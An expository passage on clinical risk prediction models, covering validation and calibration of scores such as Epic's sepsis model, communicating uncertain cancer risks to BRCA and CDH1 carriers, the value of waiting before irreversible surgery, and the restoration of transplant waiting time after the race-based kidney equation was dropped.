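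A risk score that is well calibrated in one hospital may not be in another. Researchers tested a model that predicts COVID-19 deaths on 24 groups of patients from 16 countries. On average, deaths were 65% of the number predicted. In a new group, they could plausibly be from 23% to 189% of the number predicted.

### Following people forward

In a prospective test, researchers fix the score and then wait for the outcomes, so it cannot use information recorded after the diagnosis. For BRCA1, a prospective study showed that the linkage estimates were probably too high even for women from clinic families.

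A widely used hospital score performed worse in independent tests than its developer had reported. Epic Systems, a US company that sells software for patient records, also sells this score for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The first version, from 2018, used antibiotic orders as a predictor, although doctors often order antibiotics because they already suspect an infection. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) found that this version's average discrimination in independent tests was 65%, compared with the 76% to 83% that Epic had reported.

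Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, and 731 hospitals were using it by August 2025. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the new version on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems after it had gone into use. Its discrimination was 82% to 92%, roughly in line with or better than Epic's own results, and it outperformed the old version at all four health systems.

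The scores were still hard to act on. At cutoffs that caught 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients developed sepsis. The cutoff needed to catch 60% was 14 out of 100 in one health system and 37 in another, even though each had adjusted the model to its own patients. If the first system had used a cutoff of 37, it would have missed more cases.

Hospitals can tolerate many false sepsis alarms because each may lead only to a blood test or unneeded antibiotics. They can tolerate fewer false positives when the response is surgery. If surgery is justified only when a patient's risk is above 20%, operating on every flagged patient would do more harm than good where only 13% of them have the outcome.

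Another Epic score, the End-of-Life Care Index, bears on more serious decisions. Patel and colleagues put its discrimination at 76% in independent studies, compared with 89% at the company's test sites. The comparison is somewhat unfair because two of the three independent studies covered only cancer patients, who are more alike and therefore harder to rank. In the third, which covered older adults in general, discrimination was 82%. But at one commonly reported cutoff, only 22% of the older adults flagged had the predicted outcome. The pooled results cover only discrimination, so they cannot show whether the predicted risks were too high.

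### Testing whether the score helps

A risk estimate can be accurate even if acting on it does not help patients. The Stanford surgeons had no comparison group of patients monitored with regular endoscopy, so they could not have learned from even a perfectly calibrated CDH1 score whether surgery led to better outcomes than monitoring. Researchers can test directly whether using a score helps by randomizing doctors' access to it and measuring deaths, complications and quality of life instead of counting correct predictions.

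Few medical AI products have been tested for their effect on patients' health. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, looked for trials of every AI device that the US Food and Drug Administration had authorized by December 5, 2025. They found registered trials for 34 of the 1,357 devices, and only three tested outcomes such as death or serious illness. The search relied largely on trial numbers in the agency's summaries, so it probably missed some trials, but the share tested on patients' health is still clearly tiny. Most of the devices are for radiology, and many of those help read images rather than predict a patient's future.

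### What the two checklists ask for

Two checklists cover most of these tests. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) lists 27 items that a published study of a prediction model should report. They include the target population, how well the data represent it, the outcome and its time horizon, any treatments patients received, and differences between the development and test data. Researchers should also say how they measured performance and give results for important subgroups, with confidence intervals. If they changed the proportion of ill people in the training data, they should explain any later correction.

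The checklist concerns reporting only. A study could report everything it asks for and still describe a badly inflated score.

*PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) is a tool for judging the quality of prediction models, with 16 questions about how researchers developed a model and 18 about how they tested it. The questions cover whether the sample was representative, whether training data leaked into the test, and whether researchers assessed performance properly, for example through calibration, discrimination and net benefit. If researchers enriched the training data with ill people, they should have tested the model on data without that enrichment.

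The tool also separates bias from applicability, which is useful for penetrance estimates. A careful study of families with many stomach cancers could get a good rating for bias, because its estimate may be accurate for similar families. The same study should still raise a serious concern about applicability when the estimate is used for a carrier with no affected relatives.

Neither checklist has an item on whether the decision can be undone. The same items apply to a model used to schedule a scan and one that leads to removal of the stomach, so a clinic has to decide for itself how much more evidence the second needs.

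### How many models meet these standards

Many models have not been adequately validated, including some that doctors already use. Saelmans, Seinen and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation and Updating of Clinical Prediction Models*, reviewed 56 models in clinical use. Developers had checked calibration for 32% of them, and 27% had been externally validated. The reviewers rated 86% of the publications as at high risk of bias.

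Reviews of particular fields found similar problems. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction* (2026), on sepsis in intensive care, rated 45 of 75 studies at high risk of bias. *Artificial intelligence for the diagnosis and prognosis of leprosy, leishmaniasis, and schistosomiasis* (2026) rated 90% of studies at high risk of bias in how researchers had tested their models. A high risk of bias means that the reported performance may be wrong, and the ratings depend partly on the reviewers' judgment.

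Reporting is poor too. According to *Machine learning-based COVID-19 prognostic models lag behind in reporting quality* (2026), studies of machine-learned models reported an average of 28% of the TRIPOD+AI items, while studies of conventional models reported 38% of the items on the older TRIPOD list. The comparison is harsh on the machine-learning studies, because many of them probably came out before the newer checklist existed.

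External validation is becoming more common but is still unusual. *An estimand framework to guide model and algorithm validation in predictive modelling* (2026) searched 4,354 abstracts from 2025 about clinical prediction models and found signs of external validation in 604 (13.9%). That may be an overestimate, because when the researchers read 90 apparent examples from 2021, about a fifth had only proposed an external validation. External validation is more common in some fields. *End-of-life prognostic models in advanced cancer* (2026) found that 46% of the models in its field had an independent external validation, although much of the validation work concerned a few models.

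### How much evidence to demand

Some researchers want proof of benefit before doctors rely on a score at all. Abulibdeh and colleagues argue that AI devices should have to show lasting benefit to patients, and note that new drugs need clinical trials before sale. *Risk of bias and applicability of prediction models* (2026) applied a similar standard to seven models for an infection in dialysis patients, requiring independent prospective validation, full calibration results and a demonstrated effect on patients' health. No model met it. The case for such a standard is stronger when the decision is irreversible, because a later correction cannot help people who have already acted.

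The opposing argument is that people with rare conditions would die while researchers gathered this evidence. Suppose a prospective test of a CDH1 score needs 100 cases of advanced stomach cancer. If 10% of carriers develop it between the ages of 30 and 80, researchers would have to follow 1,000 carriers for 50 years, even if none of them had surgery. The 2024 study had only 883 carriers. During those years, families like the Italian one, with its many early deaths from stomach cancer, would have no approved score to use.

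Decision theory also gives some support for acting on the best available estimate. In an example from Vickers and colleagues, someone in a hurry who must choose between two bus routes should take the one with the shorter average time, even if the difference is not statistically significant. That choice is reversible, however, because she can take the other bus tomorrow if she chooses badly.

Weakly tested models may still help patients. Saelmans and colleagues report that assessments of models in use generally found improvements in care. Many of these assessments compared care before and after a model was introduced, so other changes may explain some of the improvement. Hospitals are also probably more likely to publish successes. Most of the models predicted outcomes such as hospital admission or sepsis, for which doctors can often reconsider their response the next day.

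A possible compromise is to act once the whole confidence interval lies above the threshold. This allows for chance, but not for unrepresentative families or an outcome defined too broadly. For CDH1 carriers with three affected close relatives, the 2024 interval was 25% to 64%, so someone with a 20% threshold could choose surgery without waiting. But in 2019 the same rule would have favored surgery for male carriers in general, whose interval was 30% to 56%. In 2024, the estimate of their risk of advanced cancer was 10%.

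Delay is therefore a persuasive reason not to require a randomized trial for every rare variant, but a much weaker reason not to require the earlier tests. Researchers can define the outcome, find people recruited differently and check calibration using existing records, such as a testing company's files. A score should pass at least those tests before a clinic uses it for an irreversible decision, while prospective studies continue.

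### Why no validation is final

A score that passes every test can still fail later or elsewhere. Van Calster and colleagues argue that no model is ever truly validated, because patients differ between places, hospitals measure things differently, and both change over time. For example, EuroSCORE predicts deaths in hospital after heart surgery. In Britain and Ireland in 2001, it predicted that 5.6% of patients would die, and 4.1% did. By 2011 it predicted 7.6%, but only 2.8% died. Its discrimination, or how well it ranked patients by risk, stayed between 79% and 85% throughout, so a hospital that monitored only the ranking would have seen no problem. A patient could have turned down a worthwhile operation because the score predicted nearly three times the actual risk.

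*Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* (2024) warns that readers may wrongly take the word "validated" as a sign of approval for clinical use, and Collins and colleagues use "evaluation" instead. Van Calster and colleagues recommend a local study before a new hospital adopts a model, even if it has reassuring results from dozens of tests in varied hospitals. For a score that guides surgery, the local study would compare predicted with observed risk in the hospital's own recent patients, including those who declined the operation.

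## Telling people an uncertain risk, and deciding when to wait

A doctor explaining a risk score faces two kinds of uncertainty, however well the score has been tested. *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models* gives the example of a patient to whom a model gives a 30% risk of dying within five years. Even if 30% is exactly right, nobody knows whether he will be among the roughly 30 in 100 similar people who die in that time. The doctor may also doubt the 30% itself, because the study behind it was small or its patients were unlike this one. More research can reduce the doubt about the estimate, but it cannot show which 30 people will die.

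Suppose a carrier's risk of falling ill is either 70% or 10%, and the two are equally likely. Her overall chance is 40%, the same as if researchers had established a risk of exactly 40%. If she has to decide today and will never learn more, the uncertainty doesn't change which choice is best. But waiting may lead to a better decision if she can find out which figure is right.

### What a confidence interval leaves out

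In 1994 the BRCA linkage researchers estimated that BRCA1 carriers had an 87% risk of breast cancer by age 70, with a confidence interval of 72% to 95%. Most later averages fell below that interval, including the 65% from the 22 pooled studies and the 66% from the 2017 clinic cohort. An analysis described in The ASCO Post's *Effect of salpingo oophorectomy on breast cancer risk in women* put the risk at 61% (interval 56.7% to 66.0%) for carriers who kept their ovaries.

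A confidence interval shows how much an estimate would vary by chance if researchers repeated the study with people chosen in the same way. For a simple percentage p among n people, it extends above and below the estimate by about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n).

Suppose 85% of carriers in heavily affected families get breast cancer, compared with 60% of all carriers. A study of 100 carriers from those families would report about 85%, give or take 7 percentage points. With 10,000 carriers, the margin would shrink to 0.7 points. Neither interval would include 60%, since the margin of error doesn't account for how the families were selected. The larger study could mislead people more because it looks so precise.

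The 1994 interval may have been about right for families like those in the study. In the 2017 cohort, the risk for BRCA1 carriers with two or more affected relatives was just inside that interval, but the risk for carriers with no affected relatives was far below it.

A clinic can make the same mistake while trying to be open about uncertainty. Recchia, Lawrence and Freeman (2021), in *Investigating the presentation of uncertainty in an icon array*, report that genetic counselors in the East of England deliberately give carriers' lifetime risk of breast cancer as a range, such as 65% to 79%, which matches the confidence interval for BRCA1 carriers in the 2017 cohort. The range is better than a single figure, but it covers only chance variation among women who mostly came from cancer clinics, not the probably lower risk of carriers found by accident.

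### Numbers, words and icons

Natural frequencies express risks as counts within one group of people. In *Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks*, Schulz, Wegwarth and Giese (2025) gave 329 students a problem in this form. Of 1,000 people, 10 have a virus. A test is positive for 8 of those 10 and for 95 of the other 990. So 103 people test positive, but only 8 of them (about 8%) are infected. The most common mistake was to answer 80%, the share of infected people who test positive. A doctor could make the same mistake with a risk score that flags 80% of the people who later fall ill, by concluding that 80% of flagged people will fall ill.

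Natural frequencies clearly help people solve Bayesian reasoning problems. In *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks*, medical students solved 45% of the problems with natural frequencies and 7% with probabilities. The figures were lower, at 24% and 4%, in a meta-analysis cited by Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018) in *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*.

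Schulz and colleagues compared natural frequencies with odds. In the odds method, students start with odds of 10 to 990 and multiply the first number by 8 after a positive test. With one test, 36.2% answered correctly using natural frequencies and 21.6% using odds. With two positive tests in a row, odds worked better, but only 10.6% of answers were correct, compared with 4.9% for natural frequencies. Patients often receive information in stages too, such as a genetic result followed by a scan. *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* sensibly recommends stating how often the outcome of interest occurs, so that readers do not have to work it out.

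Verbal labels are a poor substitute for numbers. *Words or numbers?*, which pooled 10 studies, found that people who read that a side effect was "common" estimated its probability about 35 percentage points higher than people who saw a number. For "rare" side effects, the difference was about 10 points. *Evidence on Methods for Communicating Health-Related Probabilities* (Zikmund-Fisher, Benda and Ancker, 2025) reviewed 1,119 findings from 316 papers and found strong evidence for icon arrays, which show a risk as shaded figures out of a fixed total. It also supported avoiding verbal labels, "1 in X" formats and relative risks, all of which can make a risk or benefit seem larger than it is. The reviewers say more research is needed on how to communicate uncertainty.

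Recchia and colleagues tested icon arrays that show a range. They asked 1,300 UK adults to read a fictional woman's BRCA1 report, which said, for example, that about 2 to 5 of 8 women like her develop ovarian cancer. Some participants saw only text. Others also saw eight icons, with the uncertain ones in gray, in a fading gradient or between arrows. The three designs worked about equally well. People who saw icons remembered the numbers better than those who saw only text, but the difference in format explained only about 2% of the variation in how well people remembered them. Every version included a range, so the trial did not test whether people understand a range better than a single figure.

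Counseling also has a limited effect on how well women who do have a variant understand their risk. *iKNOW* describes a randomized trial of an online counseling tool in 217 BRCA carriers. After six months, 30.7% of the women who had counseling with the tool understood their breast cancer risk correctly, compared with 14.7% of the others. The tool did not increase anxiety, but about seven in ten women who used it still misunderstood a risk that could lead them to have surgery.

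### Whether admitting doubt reduces trust

Most experiments suggest that admitting an estimate is uncertain does not reduce trust in the person giving it, though doctors may worry that it will. *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* (Dries, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) combined 28 studies and found no overall effect on trust in the source. Scimex's *Numbers speak louder than words when communicating uncertainty in statistics* describes an experiment with more than 10,000 people in 12 countries. Giving a numerical range made COVID-19 statistics seem slightly less trustworthy but did not affect trust in their source. Saying only that the number could be higher or lower reduced trust in both the statistics and their source.

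*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* acknowledges that the researchers took their ranges from existing reports and could not control the widths. Patients may react differently to very wide ranges, such as the 23% to 43% for BRCA1 carriers with no affected close relatives.

The reason given for uncertainty seems to affect credibility slightly. *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* (Guo, Liu and Chen, 2025) found that admitting gaps in knowledge made information a little more credible, while reporting disagreement among experts had a small negative effect. A doctor can often describe the same facts either way, by saying that experts disagree about BRCA1 or that one study followed women from cancer clinics and another followed volunteers. The second explanation is also more useful, because it lets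 a patient judge which group she resembles.

People react very differently to being told about uncertainty. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes focus groups in which a confidence interval for the benefit of mammograms confused less-educated women and reduced their trust, while more-educated women generally wanted patients to see it. In *To what extent should doctors communicate diagnostic uncertainty with their patients?*, hearing more about unlikely diagnoses worried some participants and reassured others.

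Telling people about uncertainty can also change what they intend to do. In Norwegian and US trials reported in *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty for Adults’ Understanding*, people were less willing to wear glasses as protection against COVID-19 when they learned how uncertain the benefit was. That is a reasonable response to weak evidence. A doctor who leaves out the uncertainty to persuade a patient to have surgery is withholding information that could reasonably change her decision.

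These studies mostly concern uncertainty that researchers can quantify. *Effects of communicating scientific uncertainty on trust and decision making* notes that little is known about the effects of communicating deeper uncertainty that is hard to quantify. Selection bias often creates this kind of uncertainty.

### Risk scores from AI

Patients seem more cautious about a recommendation when AI has contributed to it. Rossi, Shamnath and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Patient Trust and Intention to Act in AI-Supported Clinical Decisions*, surveyed 1,185 US adults in mid-2024. Participants read six scenarios in which a recommendation came from a doctor alone, a doctor with a simple risk calculator or a doctor with AI. The odds that they trusted the recommendation were 41% lower with AI than with the calculator, and the odds that they were willing to follow it were 16% lower. In five of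 the six scenarios, the most popular choice was a doctor with a calculator, and about a fifth of participants preferred a doctor with AI.

Participants in the survey had been told that a calculator's results are easy to explain and that an AI's results cannot always be explained, which probably accounts for some of the gap. The decisions were hypothetical, and none involved removing a healthy organ. Patients might be more cautious about a decision that did. *Trust, Risk, and Uncertainty Surrounding the Use of AI in Health Care*, a review from October 2026, reports that people accept AI less readily in surgery than in dermatology or radiology.

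Giving doctors more information about a tool may not change how they use it. In *When Do Physicians Trust AI?*, Kim, Ryan and colleagues (2026) presented 420 US physicians with a fictional AI tool. A longer description of the tool had no detectable effect on their confidence in their decisions. Those deciding on a prescription trusted the tool slightly less than those deciding on a referral, which suggests that physicians are more careful when more is at stake. The study measured opinions, so it cannot show whether the longer description would help a doctor notice that a tool was unsuitable for a particular patient.

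Some tools display how confident the model is. In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), a study of breast cancer care, participants trusted the AI less when it showed low confidence, while high confidence made no significant difference. But a model calculates its confidence from what it learned in training, so the number, like a confidence interval, can look reassuring even when the patient comes from a population missing from the data.

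A score can also fail to affect patients because doctors rarely use it. Osmanodja, Spencker and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized trial of electronic health record implemented AI risk prediction*, studied 76 people in Berlin with poorly functioning kidney transplants. For about half of them, the doctor could see an AI estimate of the chance that the transplant would fail within a year. A year later, 39% of these patients and 40% of the others recalled discussing what to do if the transplant failed. Distress did not differ between the groups. The model ranked patients well, with 92% discrimination, but this figure is based on only ten transplant failures. All but one of the doctors said they had used the score in at most 30% of visits, so we can learn little from the trial about how patients react to such a score.

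In a November 2026 trial, *Patient‐Centred Communication About AI‐Related Information in Perioperative Care*, surgical patients who received a structured explanation of AI-related information felt much less uncertain about it than patients who received general support. They may still have misunderstood their risks, and a clear explanation of a badly calibrated score might be just as reassuring. *AI-driven high-risk pregnancy prediction* warns that patients may treat an AI probability as a certainty if nobody tells them the usual risk and how uncertain the estimate is.

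### What a risk report should state

A report should state which people the estimate is based on, the patient's remaining risk at her age, how estimates differ between populations, the date, and what could change the figure. The 2026 study of ovarian cancer in 5,713 BRCA carriers, which Cipriano summarized, is a good example.

A healthy BRCA1 carrier of 75 has a remaining risk of 8.4%, not the study's lifetime risk of 55%. For BRCA2 carriers, the risk falls from 24.1% over a lifetime to 3.7% at 75. These estimates allow for the chance that a woman will die of something else first. At the 5% threshold for considering ovary removal, surgery could still make sense for a BRCA1 carrier of 75 but probably not for a BRCA2 carrier. A woman with serious heart disease has less to gain from surgery because she is likely to have fewer years to develop cancer, and the operation is more dangerous for her.

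The date matters because even a new estimate can change quickly. *The Predicted Benefit of Bilateral Salpingo-Oophorectomy in Women* (Giannakeas, 2026), an earlier analysis of the same carriers from February 2026, estimated the remaining risk at age 75 as 11.9%. By October the estimate was 8.4%, although the estimated lifetime risk had barely changed, from 56.8% to 55.0%. The women were 42 on average when they joined, and researchers followed them for an average of 4.4 years, so few can have contributed data after 75. A woman who wanted surgery only if her risk was above 10% would have chosen it in February but not in October.

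| What to state | Example for a healthy BRCA1 carrier aged 75 |
|---|---|
| Whom the figure comes from | BRCA carriers recruited at 24 international centers between 1995 and 2024 |
| Remaining risk | 8.4%, or about 8 in 100 women like her |
| Range across populations | Lifetime risk was 44% in the 2017 cohort and 55% in this one; carriers found by chance may have a lower risk |
| Date | October 2026; an analysis in February gave 11.9% |
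| What could change it | More data on women over 75, a change in her health, or a reclassification of her variant |

For a machine-learned score, the report should also name the version of the model and the populations used to train and test it.

Carriers seem to value knowing the age at which their risk will rise. Women interviewed for *Population-based genetic risk prediction and stratification for ovarian cancer* said this knowledge let them put off worrying until then.

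*Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models* advises against always showing patients the uncertainty in an estimate, because even a single probability can be hard to understand. That is reasonable when every plausible estimate would lead to the same decision, but a patient needs to hear the range if it includes the risk at which she would choose surgery.

### The value of waiting

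Economists have studied how the chance to learn more should affect an irreversible choice. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) considered whether to develop wild land before anyone knows how much people will value it in its natural state. An owner who waits can still build next year, but one who builds now cannot restore the land if it turns out to be precious. Preserving the land therefore has extra value, even to someone who does not mind taking risks. Henry described this "irreversibility effect" the same year in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*.

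Economists call the extra value quasi-option value. The OECD explains that it exists only if the decision is irreversible, the outcome is uncertain and there is an opportunity to learn more.

The same reasoning applies to the carrier whose risk is either 70% or 10%. Count getting cancer as a loss of 1 and having surgery, which removes the risk, as a loss of 0.20. Her expected losses are

surgery now: 0.20

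never having surgery: ½ × 0.70 + ½ × 0.10 = 0.40.

If these were her only options, she should have surgery. But suppose she can wait until researchers establish which risk is right, and that waiting costs 0.03. She will then have surgery if the risk is 70% and decline it if the risk is 10%:

waiting: ½ × 0.20 + ½ × 0.10 + 0.03 = 0.18.

Waiting is slightly better, even though her average risk of 40% is twice her threshold of 20%. But if the loss from waiting is more than 0.05, she should have surgery now.

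*On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) distinguishes the value of learning for someone who waits from the net value of waiting. Here, learning is worth 0.05, but the delay loses her 0.03, so she gains only 0.02 by waiting.

People can also take part of an irreversible step now and leave the rest until later. *Information and the concept of option value* (Hanemann, 1989) showed that some of the original conclusions change if the owner can develop part of the land. A BRCA carrier can similarly have her fallopian tubes removed first and keep her ovaries until later, which delays menopause. In a UK study of 889 women described in EMJ's *Early Salpingectomy Shows Promise in Ovarian Cancer Prevention*, 45.5% chose this two-stage approach, 28.7% had both removed at once and 25.7% had no surgery. In another study, *Impact of breast cancer history on decision-making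 for ovarian cancer risk-reducing surgery*, about 78% of 1,676 women chose the two-stage approach. Women who want to keep their ovaries may be more likely to join such studies, so the share of all carriers who would choose it could be lower.

### When waiting costs too much

The example assumes that the carrier will learn her true risk. Let L be the probability that she does, and suppose she has surgery after the wait if she learns nothing. Waiting then costs

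L × 0.15 + (1 − L) × 0.20 + 0.03 = 0.23 − 0.05L,

which is below 0.20 only if L is more than 60%. Research may not be that quick. The first influential CDH1 estimates appeared in 2001 and much lower ones in 2019, so a carrier who was 20 at the start would have waited until she was 38. Someone would also have had to tell her about the new figure, and clinics do not reliably recontact patients.

Waiting is also less safe for some cancers than for others. In Arrow and Fisher's argument, waiting keeps both options open, but a carrier who gets cancer during the wait no longer has both. Among BRCA1 carriers in their forties from clinic families, about 2.8% develop breast cancer each year. If each cancer counts as a loss of 1, the expected loss from a two-year wait is more than 0.05, though early detection would reduce it. For CDH1 carriers who have regular endoscopies, the rate of deeply invasive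 cancer seems to be nearer 0.3% a year, so the expected loss from a ten-year wait would be about 0.03, although that rate comes from only two cancers.

Surveillance is a weak substitute for surgery when it cannot find cancer early. HealthDay's *Surgical add on lowers risk of ovarian cancer* reports that there is no reliable screening for ovarian cancer. But young carriers have a low risk of the disease. Giannakeas estimated that BRCA1 carriers who have their ovaries removed at 50 instead of 35 add 23.6 percentage points to their risk. In the October analysis, the estimated total risk between 30 and 50 was 23.9%. Waiting from 30 to 35 therefore adds little risk.

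Waiting can also harm people by making them anxious. In *Psychological impact of providing women with personalised 10-year breast cancer risk estimates*, women still awaiting their estimates were more anxious than women who had received them. But anxiety was low overall, only 36% of the women responded, and those with an estimate worried slightly more about cancer. The women were also waiting only for an estimate, and living for years with a known high risk could be much harder. A carrier who cannot stop thinking about cancer may reasonably put the harm of waiting above 0.05.

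Early surgery also has lasting harms. FORCE warns that removing the ovaries before menopause increases the risk of heart disease and affects fertility, bone health and sexual health. The loss of 0.20 in the example has to include all of these.

### Leaving the choice to an informed patient

Researchers can estimate the risks in this calculation, but the losses depend on what the patient cares about. Three women with the same uncertain risk and the same waiting cost can reach different decisions:

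| Loss from surgery | Surgery now | Never | Wait and learn | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.13 | Surgery now |
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.18 | Wait |
| 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.28 | Wait |

The first woman gains nothing by learning which risk is right, because surgery would be at least as good as the alternative either way. The third gains 0.12 by waiting, so she should accept a much longer or riskier delay than the second.

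Women weigh these losses differently. AMJ's *Risk-Reducing Surgery in Ovarian Risk* describes a survey in which 355 premenopausal women seeking genetic testing chose between hypothetical options. According to *Personalized Decision-Making in Risk-Reducing Surgery of the Ovaries*, they generally preferred to have both ovaries and tubes removed, but the risks of heart disease and osteoporosis and the prospect of early menopause influenced their choices. In *Preferences of BRCA mutation carriers for attributes of risk-reducing surgical options*, BRCA1 carriers aged 40 and over had a 57% probability of choosing surgery later than the recommended age of 35 to 40. A doctor who applied the guideline to all of them would override many women's considered preferences.

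The main objection to letting patients decide is that many misunderstand their risk, even after careful counseling. A patient who is frightened or believes an outdated figure can make a permanent choice she would not have made with better information. But doctors make mistakes with probabilities too, and they cannot know how much a patient would mind early menopause or years of scans. Poor understanding is therefore a weak reason to make the decision for her. It is better to explain the risk again and ask her to repeat it in her own words.

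Few patients want their doctor to decide for them, but many want help with the decision. Among the kidney patients in the Berlin trial, 48% wanted to make the final decision themselves, 44% wanted to share it with their doctor and 8% wanted the doctor to decide. Doctors can recommend an option without choosing for the patient, as long as they explain which losses they have assumed.

If a woman asks to have her stomach removed because she has read that her CDH1 variant gives her an 83% risk of cancer, she is not yet making an informed choice. Her doctor should first tell her that the 2024 study put the average risk of advanced cancer for female carriers at 6.5%, and explain how her family history changes that figure. If she still wants the operation, she may be willing to have surgery at a lower level of risk than her doctor would.

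## Revising a score that is already in use

When researchers revise a widely used score, the old version may already have affected thousands of people, most of whom will not know to ask about it. The first national attempt to find such people and make up for the error concerned a US equation that estimates current kidney function. The equation is a published formula, not a machine-learned model, and it does not predict future risk. But doctors compared its result with a fixed cutoff, as they do with a risk score, and an error in the equation kept people off the transplant list.

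### The race term in the kidney equation

Measuring how fast the kidneys filter blood is difficult, so laboratories estimate it from creatinine, a waste product in the blood, and factors such as age and sex. This estimate is called the estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), and a lower number means worse kidney function. Obayemi, Fonteh and colleagues (2026), in *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation*, trace the error to an equation published in 1999, which raised the result by 21% for Black patients. A later version raised it by 16%. The developers made this adjustment because Black people supposedly have more muscle, which produces creatinine. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (2026), the adjustment relied partly on studies with few Black patients.

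A patient who is not yet on dialysis can start collecting waiting time for a transplant only once her eGFR is 20 or lower, and waiting time largely determines who gets the next kidney. With the 21% increase, a Black patient's unadjusted result had to fall to 16.5 (20 / 1.21) before she qualified. If it fell by 2 points a year, she would qualify about 1.7 years later than a white patient with the same blood test, age and sex.

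In 2021 a task force of two kidney organizations recommended an equation without race. Some specialists saw this as a political concession at the expense of accuracy. In the developers' own tests, published that year in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the existing equation overestimated Black patients' measured kidney function by a median of 3.7 points. Deleting only the race term would have made it underestimate by 7.1 points, so the developers recalculated all the weights without race. The new equation was 3.6 points too low for Black patients and 3.9 points too high for everyone else. Errors remained, but Black patients no longer had to be sicker than others to qualify. Most people in these tests had much healthier kidneys than transplant candidates, for whom the errors are probably smaller.

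### Restoring lost waiting time

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which runs the US waiting lists, banned race-based equations from July 27, 2022. The ban helped new patients but did not restore the time that those already waiting had lost. UNOS's *Waiting time adjustment approved for kidney transplant candidates affected by race-based calculation* dates a second policy to January 5, 2023. Within a year, hospitals were required to inform every kidney candidate, search the records of Black candidates and apply to have their lost time restored. Candidates qualified if an old test had put their eGFR above 20 and a calculation without race would have put it at 20 or below.

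By June 2025, 21,119 people had received credit for extra waiting time, with a median of 1.7 years and a total of 51,061 years (HealthDay, *Wait Time Modification Policy Tied to Increase in Kidney Transplants*, 2026, reporting on a study in JAMA Internal Medicine). During the study period, 7,484 of them received a kidney, though some would have received one anyway.

The researchers estimated the policy's effect by comparing trends in transplant rates before and after it began. The rate for Black candidates rose by 5.3 transplants per 1,000 listings when the policy took effect. The rate for other candidates barely changed. Both then declined at the same pace, so the gain seems to have lasted.

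A before-and-after comparison of Black candidates alone would have been misleading. Li (2024), in *2 Year Race-Neutral eGFR Calculations Monitoring Report*, found that Black candidates' chance of a transplant from a deceased donor within a year of listing rose from 23.7% to 26.9% after the 2022 ban. Asian candidates' chance rose about as much, from 18.0% to 21.3%, although neither policy was meant to help them. Deaths on the waiting list also fell in every group.

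Extra waiting time moves people up a list without creating any kidneys, so the stable rate for other candidates does not prove that nobody lost out, as some doctors have claimed. Oza (2026), in *Removing race from kidney function algorithm helped more Black patients access transplants*, reports that Rohan Khazanchi, who led the study, cautioned that the supply of kidneys may have grown over the same years. If it did, some of the additional kidneys would probably have gone to other candidates without the policy. That is a reason to describe the policy as a fairer order of priority rather than a gain that left nobody worse off.

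### Patients whom the correction could not reach

Fewer than a third of Black candidates received extra time. Many had never been affected, but others had lost time and could not prove it. At Northwestern Medicine in Chicago, Obayemi and colleagues followed 274 Black patients whom the transplant network had identified as possible candidates for a correction:

| What happened | Patients |
|---|---|
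| Received extra waiting time | 109 |
| No qualifying laboratory records found | 104 |
| Already removed from the list | 26 |
| Already had a transplant | 26 |
| Had died | 9 |

Of the 213 who could still have benefited, almost half lacked the records. Some may never have had a qualifying result, and others probably had tests at clinics whose records the hospital could not access. The 109 who succeeded gained between one month and 21 years.

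The remedy favored people who had seen doctors regularly before their kidneys failed. Someone who first learned of her illness when she needed emergency dialysis had no old test result to correct. Hospitals also differed in how many corrections they obtained. In *A Race-Inclusive Policy Kept Many Black Patients Off the Kidney Transplant Waiting* (Glasgow, 2026), the transplant researcher Jesse Schold suggests that some hospitals may have been better at finding old results. An inflated eGFR had kept some people from ever being referred to a transplant hospital. They were not on any list, so nobody was required to look for them.

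A place in a queue is also unusually easy to restore. The network could give a patient back 1.7 years of priority, although it could not undo her years on dialysis. No similar correction is possible for someone who had her stomach removed because her risk was overestimated.

### Correcting, rescaling and retraining

Once a developer knows that a risk score is wrong, the simplest repairs leave the model alone and adjust its output. They use the odds, p / (1 − p), and their logarithm, the log-odds:

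new log-odds = a + b × old log-odds.

Correcting the baseline means setting b to 1 and choosing a so that the average prediction matches the average outcome. This multiplies everyone's odds by the same number. In 2011, EuroSCORE predicted that 7.6% of patients would die, but 2.8% did. Multiplying the odds by about 0.35 would roughly close that gap, and a patient with a score of 20% would then get 8%. The developer needs only recent patients from the target population and a modest number of outcomes. With 50 deaths, the margin of error for the overall death rate is about ±28% of that rate.

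This repair works only if the score is wrong by a similar factor for everyone. The kidney equation was wrong mainly for one group. Lowering every patient's result until the average was right would have left Black patients' results too high and made other patients' results too low.

Rescaling also changes b, which helps when scores are too extreme. Models trained on too few patients often produce such scores because they fit chance patterns in their data. With b at 0.5 and a at 0, a score of 80% becomes 67% and 20% becomes 33%. To rescale, the developer needs outcomes from people across the whole range of scores, but a clinic may have few people at the top, where irreversible decisions are most likely. Neither repair changes the ranking as long as b is positive, so neither can help a model that ranks people badly.

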